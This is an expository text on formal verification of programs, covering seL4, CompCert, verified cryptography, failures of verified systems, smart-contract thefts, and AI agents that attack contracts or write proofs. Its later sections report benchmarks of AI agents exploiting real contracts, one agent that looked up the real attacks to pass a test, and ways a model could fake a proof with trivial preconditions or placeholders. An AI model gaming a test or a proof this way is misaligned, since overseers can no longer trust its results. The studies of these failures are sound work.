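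Someone who wants a package with no unsafe code can require the setting `forbid(unsafe_code)`, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block in the package, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The setting doesn't cover the package's dependencies, and a program like Bun, which calls C code directly, couldn't use it throughout.

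## What has the verification of whole programs achieved, and where have verified programs failed?

The repaired ten-line function can drop the word "cancelled" from a payment instruction, and a type checker will still accept it. To rule out that kind of fault, a proof has to cover what the program computes, so it needs a specification. The specification of a single function usually consists of a precondition, which the caller must guarantee before the call, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns if the precondition was met.

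### Proving that a loop adds up a list

This function adds up the n numbers in a list a:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + a[i]
    i = i + 1
return s
```

Let S(k) be the sum of the first k numbers, so that S(0) = 0 and S(k + 1) = S(k) + a[k]. The precondition is that n ≥ 0 and the list has n numbers. The postcondition is that the result equals S(n).

As in proof-carrying code, the loop needs an invariant, here one that is true every time the program reaches the test `i < n`. A suitable one is "0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = S(i)": at any moment, s is the sum of the numbers added so far. This gives five proof obligations:

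1. **Start.** If n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 0 = S(0). Both follow from the definitions.
2. **Reading the list.** If 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so a[i] exists.
3. **One pass.** If 0 ≤ i ≤ n, s = S(i) and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and s + a[i] = S(i + 1). The first part holds because i and n are whole numbers, and the second is the definition of S(i + 1).
4. **End.** If 0 ≤ i ≤ n, s = S(i) and i is not less than n, then s = S(n). This holds because i must equal n.
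5. **Stopping.** If i < n, then n − i is positive, and each pass lowers it by 1. A whole number can't fall forever without dropping below zero.

If the programmer had started with i = 1, the first obligation would require 0 = S(1), which is false unless the first number is 0. With "0 ≤ i ≤ n" alone as the invariant, the fourth obligation would fail, because that invariant is true throughout but does not constrain s.

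The proof also treats s as an ordinary whole number. A signed 32-bit variable can't hold more than 2,147,483,647, so a list containing that number and 1 breaks the third obligation. One remedy is to strengthen the precondition to require that every partial sum fits in 32 bits, which all callers must then guarantee. Experts have missed this kind of gap. Jon Bentley gave a correctness argument for binary search in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, and Java's library used much the same method. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the Java version, reported that it failed on lists of more than about a billion items because the sum of two positions overflowed.

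### Refinement

Refinement extends this kind of reasoning to whole systems. A team writes a simple model of the system and proves that the code does only what the model allows.

A kernel, for example, keeps a queue of threads, the tasks waiting for the processor. In the model, the queue is a plain list such as [X, Y, Z], and removing Y gives [X, Z]. In the code, each thread's record contains the addresses of the next and previous threads. To remove Y, the code must change X's "next" address to point to Z and Z's "previous" address to point to X.

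The proof needs a relation R that defines when the computer's memory matches the model. Here, R requires that following the "next" addresses gives the model's list, and that every "previous" address leads back to the thread before. For each operation, the team then proves:

> If R(m, q) holds and the code changes the memory from m to m′, then the model can change its state from q to some q′ for which R(m′, q′) holds.

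If this is true for each operation, it is true for any sequence of them. Suppose a programmer forgets to update Z's "previous" address. A test that walks forward through the queue still finds [X, Z], but Z points back to Y, whose memory the kernel may soon reuse. The proof fails at this operation because R requires the backward addresses to be right as well.

Once the proof is complete, people can study the model instead of the code, because any rule about states that holds in every run of the model also holds in every run of the code.

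### The seL4 kernel

The best-known refinement proof is of seL4, a microkernel that a team in Sydney verified in 2009. A microkernel does little more than keep programs apart, pass messages between them and control access to memory and the processor. File systems and device drivers run as ordinary programs outside it.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel's C code behaves only as its abstract specification allows, whatever the programs running on it do. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a malicious program cannot crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

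The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof was 200,000 lines long in Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line of code. It took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on general research and tools. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Most of the proof effort went into more than 150 invariants, such as the rule that addresses in a queue match in both directions.

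Before the team began the proof about the C code in earnest, students had used the kernel and work had begun on porting it to another type of processor. That early work had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144, many of them typing errors or missing checks. Later changes took a lot of work to re-verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify.

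By March 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026). They now also cover the specification itself, showing for example that the kernel can keep one program from reading or changing another's data. On supported processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. But the proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core, and a version with stricter control over processor time was still unverified. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further gaps, including about 340 lines of assembly, 1,200 lines of startup code and the hardware. The proofs also assume that devices able to write directly to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.

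DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested what such a kernel adds to a real aircraft in its HACMS program, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Security testers first took control of a small drone running conventional software. Engineers then rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter's mission computer ran seL4, with the camera software confined to a compartment running Linux. The testers had six weeks and started with full control of that compartment. They could crash the camera software, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight.

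Most of the helicopter's software was unverified, so the trial mainly tested whether the kernel could contain an attack on one part. Six weeks without a break-in is good evidence that it could, though much weaker than a proof. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, reports that nobody compromised a similar drone at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024. Larger systems are much harder to verify. According to Heiser, the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

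### The CompCert compiler

Xavier Leroy of Inria, a French research institute, and his colleagues wrote and verified CompCert, a C compiler, in the proof assistant Rocq. They proved that the machine code's observable behavior, such as its input and output, is behavior that C's rules allow for the source program. The guarantee applies when the compiler produces machine code without reporting an error and the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined.

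The theorem therefore doesn't cover the original ten-line function when it receives a 65-character message. It also doesn't guarantee that CompCert will compile every valid program.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof took about 3 person-years and the whole project came to 42,000 lines of Rocq. About three quarters of those lines were proof. The paper's author recently had an AI agent write a smaller compiler proof in four days. In Leroy's tests, the compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC at its usual optimization level.

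### Verified cryptography

Cryptographic routines suit verification because they are short, seldom change and have a mathematical definition. A common one multiplies numbers modulo the prime 2<sup>255</sup> − 19. These numbers don't fit into a 64-bit register, so the code splits each into several pieces, often five, and carries from one piece to the next, as in long multiplication. A mistake in a carry may affect so few inputs that random tests almost never catch it. Verifying such a routine means proving that if the pieces of both inputs are within certain limits, the pieces of the output represent the correct product and are within limits too. The next multiplication can then safely use them.

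Cryptographic code can compute the right result and still leak its key through its running time. HACL\*, a cryptographic library developed at Inria, Microsoft and other institutions, comes with proofs that no branch or memory address in its code depends on a secret. This prevents the most common timing leaks, although the processor could still leak secrets in other ways. For the first version, from 2017, a tool generated about 7,000 lines of C from about 23,000 lines of code and proof.

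Hundreds of millions of people now use verified cryptographic code. Firefox adopted routines from the HACL\* library in 2017, and the Linux kernel uses one too. Google's cryptographic library, which Chrome relies on, includes arithmetic from MIT's Fiat-Crypto project, and Amazon uses verified assembly code in its own library. In 2022 a researcher disclosed a buffer overflow in the code that Python used for SHA-3, a standard hash function. By April 2025, Python's developers had replaced all of its default hash functions with about 15,000 lines of verified C code from HACL\*. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Microsoft is verifying its SymCrypt library in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, has announced a joint project to verify the protocol and Rust code of the messaging app Signal.

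All of these proofs cover routines or parts of a library. The browser around them is still unverified.

### Random tests of compilers

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah independently tested CompCert with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. Each program avoided undefined behavior and ended by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

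"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the C source and which the proof didn't yet cover, made it produce wrong code. In two more cases, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's formal model of the processor lacked that limit, but the assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, caught the error.

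The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified optimization passes, where the other compilers had many. After Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end, they found no wrong code from the development version in about six years of processor time. This is probably the best evidence that a proof can remove a class of bugs in practice, because the same testing kept exposing them in every other compiler.

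### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reported less comforting results in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several machines that have to keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. The team reviewed and tested three verified ones: Microsoft's IronFleet, MIT's Chapar, and their own university's Verdi.

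"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. In Verdi, one of the systems studied, a client could send specially formed text that the server read as additional commands. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs made a crash of the proving software look like a successful proof.

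None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement. The proofs did help, because these protocols are usually the hardest part to get right, but a correct protocol is of little use to someone whose server crashes.

### The lean-zip case

In February 2026, de Moura, Lean's chief architect, announced that AI agents had converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, to Lean. Kim Morrison of Lean FRO ran the experiment with Claude and little human guidance. The Lean version, lean-zip, passed the original library's tests, and Claude then proved several theorems about it. The main one, for any data under 1 gigabyte and any compression level, is:

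> decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem is useful but narrow. On its own, it would also be true of a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged. It doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor didn't produce, which are the kind an attacker will send. The 1-gigabyte limit was a side effect of how Claude built the proof.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published that April, programming-languages researcher Kiran Gopinathan described how another Claude agent attacked the code. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't assume the code had no bugs. The agent then used fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. Over 105 million runs, they exposed two faults.

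One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. Nobody had written a specification for this parser or proved anything about it.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To make room for n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. When n was the 64-bit maximum, 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wrapped around and the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It could then write far more data than that space could hold. Lean's theorems don't cover this code, and the fault affected every version of Lean 4 until Lean (2026) fixed it on April 14.

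The post's title started an argument. John Regehr (2026), one of the developers of Csmith, praised the work for finding "real problems" in formally verified code and compared it with his own tests of CompCert. Georg Weissenbacher (2026) objected that the problems were in code that nobody had verified. He called the missing specification a failure of validation (checking that a specification covers what users need) rather than verification (checking that the code meets the specification).

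Weissenbacher is right about the proofs, since neither fault contradicts a theorem. The post is inconsistent because it first describes the tested code as "purely the verified code" and later explains that the archive parser had no theorems. But Lean's supporters had encouraged the misunderstanding. In his March talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura claimed that the AI had proved the code correct "For every possible input", and he didn't mention the size limit at that point. By May, he had added the narrower phrase "Round-trip correctness". A consumer who opens a stranger's ZIP file runs the parser and the runtime as well as the verified code.

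The fuzzers found no memory errors in the code compiled from Lean, but Lean's type system and its checks on array accesses would rule out most such errors even without the theorems. The test was also short, at about 13 days of processor time compared with six years for CompCert. Most people still use the original C library, and t0yv0 (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that the proof covers only the Lean translation.

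### Where the faults lay

| Place | Faults |
|---|---|
| Specification | 3 of the 16 bugs in distributed systems; the missing limit in CompCert's processor model; the missing specification for lean-zip's archive parser |
| Unverified surroundings | 6 bugs in CompCert's front end; 11 of the 16 bugs in distributed systems |
| Tools | 2 of the 16 bugs in distributed systems; the memory error in Lean's runtime |
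| Hardware | Meltdown, a processor flaw that affected seL4 on Intel machines |

Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors, even if the kernel's code was correct. seL4's developers had to add a workaround. Heiser also warns of Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. A proof that assumes working hardware doesn't apply during either attack.

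None of the faults in the table was in code with a correct proof of the property that failed. A flaw in a proof kernel could let an incorrect proof pass, and Lean's developers fixed one such flaw in July 2026, but none of these failures had that cause. These results are encouraging, although they come from a handful of projects, most of them by leading specialists.

This also suggests that a consumer should look for the remaining faults where verified code meets everything else. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test those places, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

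## What have smart contracts shown about verification when errors cost money?

A fault in a smart contract can cost its users everything they have deposited, often within seconds. The teams behind large contracts therefore pay for expert audits and sometimes for machine-checked proofs, and they pay people who report bugs. Most of the contracts discussed here run on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such programs, or on other chains that use the same bytecode.

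Contracts suit verification for several reasons. They are short, because Ethereum limits the size of a contract's bytecode (for years, to about 24 kilobytes). Every computer that runs the chain must get the same result from the same call, so a contract can use only data recorded on the chain. Contracts also hold assets directly, so many important properties are simple statements about sums.

Smart contracts also need verification more than most programs do. Anyone can call a contract without giving a name, and attackers can study its public bytecode for as long as they like. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 attacks on contracts from 2020 to 2026, and in 79% of them the source code was public too. Only 153 of the 541 cases involved a proxy, a forwarding contract that lets its owner replace the code behind it, so in the rest the faulty code was permanent.

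### The flaw behind the DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from it, worth more than $50 million at the time. Most Ethereum users then adopted a one-time change to the chain that returned the money.

A simplified contract shows the flaw. It holds 100 coins, its ledger says that it owes its users 100 in total, and one user is owed 10. That user withdraws by calling this function:

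```
withdraw():
    a = owed[caller]
    send a coins to caller
    owed[caller] = 0
```

The `withdraw` function pays before it clears the debt. On Ethereum, the recipient can be another contract, whose code can run when it receives coins. That code can call `withdraw` again before the first call finishes, a trick called reentrancy. The ledger still lists the debt, so the contract pays again each time.

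| Step | Coins held | Sum owed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| The first call pays 10 | 90 | 100 |
| A second call, made during the first payment, pays 10 | 80 | 100 |
| A third call, made during the second payment, pays 10 | 70 | 100 |
| All three calls set the user's debt to 0 | 70 | 90 |

The attacker was owed 10 coins but has received 30, so the contract holds only 70 of the 90 coins it owes the other users.

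The invariant that should have prevented this is that the contract holds at least as many coins as it owes, or H ≥ D. (The two can't be required to be equal, because anyone can send the contract coins that it owes to nobody.) A careless proof would compare the state before and after one withdrawal of amount a. Both totals fall by a, so the proof only has to show that if H ≥ D, then H − a ≥ D − a, which is true. But it assumes that nothing else happens between the payment and the last line.

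Since the recipient's code can call back, the invariant must already hold when that code starts to run. At that point the contract has paid but has not cleared the debt, so the obligation is:

> if H ≥ D, then H − a ≥ D

With H = D = 100 and a = 10, this requires 90 ≥ 100, which is false, so the proof fails at the first payment, before the attacker has taken any extra coins. The final state, with 70 held and 90 owed, confirms that the proof failed because of a real fault.

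Swapping the last two lines fixes the bug. The contract then clears the debt before it pays, so both totals have already fallen by a when the recipient's code starts, and a nested call reads a debt of 0 and pays nothing. The invariant still allows some other faults. A contract that erased a user's balance without paying would satisfy it, so a fuller specification would add that a user's balance falls only by the amount the user receives.

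Programmers now know reentrancy well, but it still accounts for 9% of the cases that Huang and colleagues collected, compared with 32% for accounting errors and 23% for manipulated prices.

### Rule checkers, a model of the machine, and Move

Certora sells one of the most widely used tools for proving such properties, the Certora Prover. The user writes rules, such as "if H ≥ D before a call, then H ≥ D after it". The Prover combines each rule with the contract's bytecode into a formula that has a solution only if some call breaks the rule, and SMT solvers search for a solution. The user has to trust this translation, the solvers, and any simplifications made to keep the formula manageable. For example, the faulty `withdraw` passes if the user tells the tool to assume that outside code never calls back.

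Everett Hildenbrandt and colleagues published KEVM in 2018. It is an executable semantics, a set of mathematical rules that define what each instruction of the Ethereum machine does and that a computer can run. The rule for addition takes two numbers and returns their sum modulo 2<sup>256</sup>, so a proof has to account for overflow. Because the rules are executable, the team could run Ethereum's official tests on them, more than 40,000, and KEVM passed. A proof in KEVM depends on the rules matching what Ethereum's computers do, and on the proof tool and its solver working correctly. Like Certora's tool, KEVM works on bytecode, so the user doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

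A third approach is to change the language. Facebook's engineers designed Move for a planned digital currency, and the blockchains Aptos and Sui now use versions of it. Move's type rules let a program transfer a coin but not copy it or lose it by accident. The original language also couldn't call a function chosen while the program was running, which ruled out the kind of callback used in the DAO attack. Programmers can write conditions next to each function, and the Move Prover translates them into formulas for an SMT solver to check. Programmers still have to trust that translation, the solver, and the software that enforces Move's type rules on the chain.

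A program can be written in Move without anyone having proved it correct. In May 2025 attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. Every step obeyed Move's type rules, but a function in the exchange's math library that was supposed to stop numbers that were too large let some through.

Many teams use bounded search, which takes less work than a proof. A tool looks for a violation within a fixed number of calls or loop passes. It would find the DAO flaw at once, because two nested calls are enough to expose it, but a search that stops at five deposits would miss a fault that appears only after the hundredth. Raising the limit soon becomes impractical because a contract with ten functions allows 1,000 sequences of three calls and 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of twenty, even before counting the possible arguments to each call. An invariant proof avoids this growth because it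 covers sequences of any length.

### Balancer: true proofs of the wrong properties

On November 3, 2025, attackers took more than $125 million from the exchange Balancer and from copies of its code. Balancer had already been through audits, proofs and bug bounties. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that about $45 million was recovered.

Balancer keeps tokens in pools. Anyone can swap one token for another, and people who deposit tokens receive shares in the pool. The flaw was in the rounding. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, give typical numbers from the attack. If a user asks for 17 units of a token with an exchange rate of about 1.058, the pool should treat this as 17.99 units, but the code drops the fraction and calculates the price for 17, about 5.5% too little. This is harmless in ordinary trades, because the pool loses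 less than one unit and each token consists of 10<sup>18</sup> units.

The attackers made the rounding error matter by first draining the pool. Balancer let a user owe it shares until the end of a batch of swaps, so the attackers traded shares they didn't have for nearly all of the pool's tokens. Once the balances were tiny, they repeated a sequence of three swaps, one of which exploited the rounding. Each round lowered the calculated value of a share, so at the end the attackers could buy the shares they owed at the lower price and keep the difference.

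Brener and colleagues report in their post-mortem that OpenZeppelin's second audit ended on September 10, 2021, ten days before Balancer added the type of pool that was later attacked. The code already contained a warning, in a comment, that rounding was safe only as long as nobody changed how the scaling factor worked, and the new pool changed how it worked.

Another security company, Trail of Bits, came closer to catching the bug. According to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), its auditors reported the same rounding problem in a related pool in October 2021, but marked it "undetermined severity" because they couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. When they reviewed the vulnerable pools in 2022, the library containing the math was outside the agreed scope.

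Certora had proved properties of Balancer's stable pools in 2022. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists two: users' shares never add up to more than the total supply, and nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Both can stay true during a theft like this one. Suppose a pool has 1,000 coins and 1,000 shares, and it loses one coin in an underpriced swap. The number of shares hasn't changed, so both properties still hold, but each share is now worth 0.999 coins instead of 1.

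In the DAO example, the contract owed each user a fixed number of coins, so comparing totals was enough. A pool share is a claim on whatever the pool contains, so protecting its owner requires a property about the share's value. In hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have exposed the flaw: no operation may lower the value of a share, and swapping one token for another and back must never produce a gain.

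Even those might not have been enough in 2022. To keep the proofs manageable, Certora had replaced some of the pool's math functions with simplified versions, which it concedes can hide small rounding errors. For the next version of Balancer, it did prove the property about swapping back and forth, but only for simplified pools, because the full calculations were too complex for the tool. It relied on tests for the rest.

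### KelpDAO: a valid signature on a false message

The $292 million theft from KelpDAO in April 2026 didn't depend on a fault in a contract. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, and its bridge lets owners move the token between blockchains. A contract on Ethereum holds the tokens and releases them when it receives a message that someone has sent the same amount back from another chain.

An Ethereum contract can't read data from another chain directly, so it relies on verifiers, services that read the other chain and sign messages about it. KelpDAO's contract required a signature from only one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to March 6, when an attacker tricked one of its developers into installing malware. The attacker later altered two of the servers from which the verifier read the other chain, so that they returned false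 data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools. On April 18 the attacker flooded an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier with only the altered servers. The verifier signed a message about a transfer that had never happened, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH.

LayerZero Labs reported what happened at each layer of the system. The signing keys stayed secret and the contract checked the signature correctly, but the data sources failed, and so did the decision to require only one verifier. The company has an interest in this account because it puts part of the blame on its customer, KelpDAO, which it says had reduced the number of verifiers from two to one. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default (The Block, *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*, 2026) and that LayerZero had approved the setting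 (The Defiant, *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*).

OpenZeppelin also says the contracts performed as written, and Runtime Verification, the company that maintains KEVM, says every audited part on the chain performed "exactly as specified". These statements describe audits and observed behavior, not a formal proof that the bridge was correct. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) adds that the number of verifiers was a setting outside the audit's scope.

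A proof of the contract alone would probably not have helped. It could show that the contract releases tokens only if the required verifiers have signed, which was true throughout the attack. Users needed to know that the contract releases tokens only if someone has sent the same amount from the other chain, which follows only if we also assume that the verifiers never sign a false message. Runtime Verification argues that a formal model of the whole bridge would have forced the team to state this assumption and consider what happens if it fails. The company sells such models, but its argument is sound, since one compromised verifier was enough to release everything.

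LayerZero Labs now refuses to be the only required verifier. If two verifiers each had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and they failed independently, the chance of both being compromised that year would be 0.01%. Two verifiers that read from the same servers would not fail independently.

### Do audits, bounties or proofs reduce losses?

There seems to be no public dataset showing how many audited, bounty-covered and formally verified contracts exist and how many of each lost money. The collections researchers use contain only contracts that attackers robbed, so researchers can't calculate a loss rate from them.

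Simply comparing theft rates for audited and unaudited contracts would also mislead. Contracts that hold a lot of money attract more attackers, and their owners are more likely to pay for an audit. Suppose attackers robbed 2% of audited contracts and 0.5% of the others. Audits could still be very effective if few attackers had targeted the unaudited contracts. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of verification, because a team that pays for proofs may also hire better programmers and write simpler code.

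A few huge cases account for most of the losses. In the collection by Huang and colleagues, the median attacker made $49,000 and the average was $2.1 million. One case accounted for $513 million of the $1.1 billion total, so a comparison in dollars would depend heavily on which group included it.

Labels like "audited" and "verified" also don't show what was checked. Four audit firms had reviewed Balancer's code, each with a different assignment. Its bug bounty had been open to anyone, yet the flaw survived about four years. Counts of the bugs that bounties and audits find, like the app stores' counts of blocked apps, don't show how many remain. Someone who finds a bug may also prefer to exploit it rather than report it. Still, OpenZeppelin says it has found more than 700 critical or high-severity flaws before release, which is good evidence that audits remove serious faults.

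Many of the largest thefts would fall outside any such comparison because they didn't exploit flaws in a contract's code. In February 2025, attackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by compromising the software its staff used to approve transfers. That was more than the total for all the attacks in Huang and colleagues' collection. LayerZero Labs attributes the theft to the same North Korean group that it blames for the KelpDAO attack.

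The best available evidence therefore comes from post-mortems of individual incidents. Balancer's proofs covered too little, and KelpDAO's main weakness was outside its contracts. Neither case shows a proved property that turned out to be false, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often that happens.

### How well AI agents attack contracts, and at what cost

Smart contracts are also convenient for testing AI agents, because a researcher can copy the chain as it was just before a real attack, let an agent attack the copy, and check the agent's balance afterwards. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published such a test, done in a project for Anthropic, using 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts. Some of those attacks could have been in the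 models' training data. On contracts exploited after the training data ended, three models together succeeded in 56% of cases, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 13 of 20.

The researchers then ran a GPT-5 agent once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. It found two it could exploit. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per vulnerable contract found.

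Later tests varied in how much help they gave agents. EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses flaws from past audits. Software checks each attack by replaying it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* (2026). *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model it tested, and gave no hints. Huang and colleagues told the agents which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had.

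a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes another test, in which an agent running GPT-5.4 had to exploit 20 contracts with manipulable prices. The agent seemed to do well until the researchers noticed that it had looked up the real attacks on the blockchain. They blocked this and reran the test, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*.

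| Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| EVMbench, best agent | 72% of a selected set of flaws |
| Peng and colleagues, five agents on 22 new thefts | 0 of 110 attempts |
| a16z crypto, real attacks visible | 10 of 20 |
| The same test, real attacks hidden | 2 of 20 |
| Huang and colleagues, best agent | 43.7%, measured as the average share of the real attacker's profit |

The EVMbench figure comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, which also reports that the agent best at finding flaws detected 45.6% of them.

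These results differ partly because agents do much better when they know where the flaw is or have seen the attack before. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent could turn one into a profitable attack. One of the three researchers works for BlockSec, which sells audits, so the company has an interest in their conclusion that human auditors remain necessary. But their tests were the best protected against models that remember old attacks. The tests ran in early March 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the lack of profitable attacks is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

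The costs vary much less. The best agent in the test by Huang and colleagues cost $2.39 per contract, about twice the December figure. A professional audit often costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### What cheap attacks do to the value of a proof

Many flawed contracts used to be safe because examining them wasn't worth an expert's time. If a person charged $1,000 to examine each of the 2,849 contracts and also found two flaws, the search would pay only if those flaws were worth more than about $1.4 million each. At $1.22 per contract, the break-even point is $1,738 per flaw. Developers can therefore no longer assume that attackers will ignore a small contract.

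Repeated searches also weaken the assurance from an audit or test. If a flaw remains and each search has a 1% chance of finding it, ten independent searches have about a 10% chance, and 500 have more than 99%. Runs of the same model aren't fully independent, so the real chance grows more slowly. But if nobody can change a contract, attackers can also search it with every better model released later.

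A proof doesn't weaken in this way. If the repaired `withdraw` is proved to satisfy its invariant whatever other contracts do, no number of searches will find a way to make the contract owe more than it holds, as long as the trusted base is sound. This advantage matters more as searching for attacks gets cheaper. But it covers only the properties in the proof, and an attacking agent can look for anything that makes money. Trail of Bits observes that attackers turned to rounding errors as easier targets became scarce. They will probably turn next to whatever the proofs leave out.

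The contract's owner should run the same search first, for the same few dollars. But the owner has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one, and the best agent that Peng and colleagues tested on past audits missed more than half.

Whether a team chooses a proof also depends on how much work it takes, which until recently meant months of specialists' time. AI may be changing that. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes AI agents that write both code and Lean proofs for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly.

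## Can AI systems write the proofs?

Very few people can write machine-checked proofs about programs. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like those for seL4. AI systems can now write many machine-checked proofs about programs by working in a loop with a checker. The model proposes code, annotations (such as loop invariants) and a proof. If the checker returns an error instead of accepting them, the model revises its work and tries again.

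### The loop on a small function

Suppose a model has to write the message-copying function to the specification suggested at the start: copy the message and return its length if it fits (0 ≤ len ≤ 64), and otherwise change nothing and return −1. The model first proposes this code, with the loop invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ len:

```c
int store(const char *msg, int len)
{
    if (len > 64) return -1;
    int i = 0;
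    while (i < len) {
        buffer[i] = msg[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return len;
}
```

The checker rejects it because the invariant is false at the start when len is −5. This is a real bug, since the function would return −5 where the specification requires −1. The model changes the first test to `len < 0 || len > 64`.

The checker can now prove that every write stays inside the buffer, but it can't yet prove that the function copies the message. It returns a counterexample in which i = 1, len = 1, and `buffer[0]` differs from `msg[0]`. The program can never reach that state, but the invariant allows it. The model strengthens the invariant by requiring that `buffer[k]` equal `msg[k]` for every k from 0 to i − 1.

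The third, subtler error is that `msg` might point into the buffer itself, in which case a write to the buffer would also change the message. The model adds a precondition that the two areas of memory don't overlap, and the checker accepts the proof.

The first repair corrected the code and the second corrected only the proof, but the third changed the specification. That change was reasonable, although every caller must now keep messages outside the buffer. A model allowed to add preconditions could also have required `len` to be 0, which would make the proof trivial and the function useless. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a prover that blocks such shortcuts. It freezes the statement the model must prove, rejects any file that contains `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and allows only axioms from a fixed list.

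With those precautions, a wrong proof costs only time, which is why Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses for AI models. A proof checker has a real advantage here over review by a person or another model. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of bad submissions, an agent that submits 100 bad ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A sound proof checker accepts none of them, however often the agent tries. (If the checker has a flaw, more attempts make it more likely that an agent will hit on it.)

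Some loops use a weaker checker. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the principle that "agents propose, solvers verify", but its solver does only a bounded search.

### 239 fuzz tests turned into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem presented OSS-Verify, the largest application of this loop to existing software so far. The project used existing tests to avoid writing specifications. Many open-source libraries have a fuzz harness, a short function that passes a fuzzer's random bytes to the library. OSS-Verify tries to prove that the harness doesn't crash on any input below 64 megabytes, instead of running it on many inputs. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

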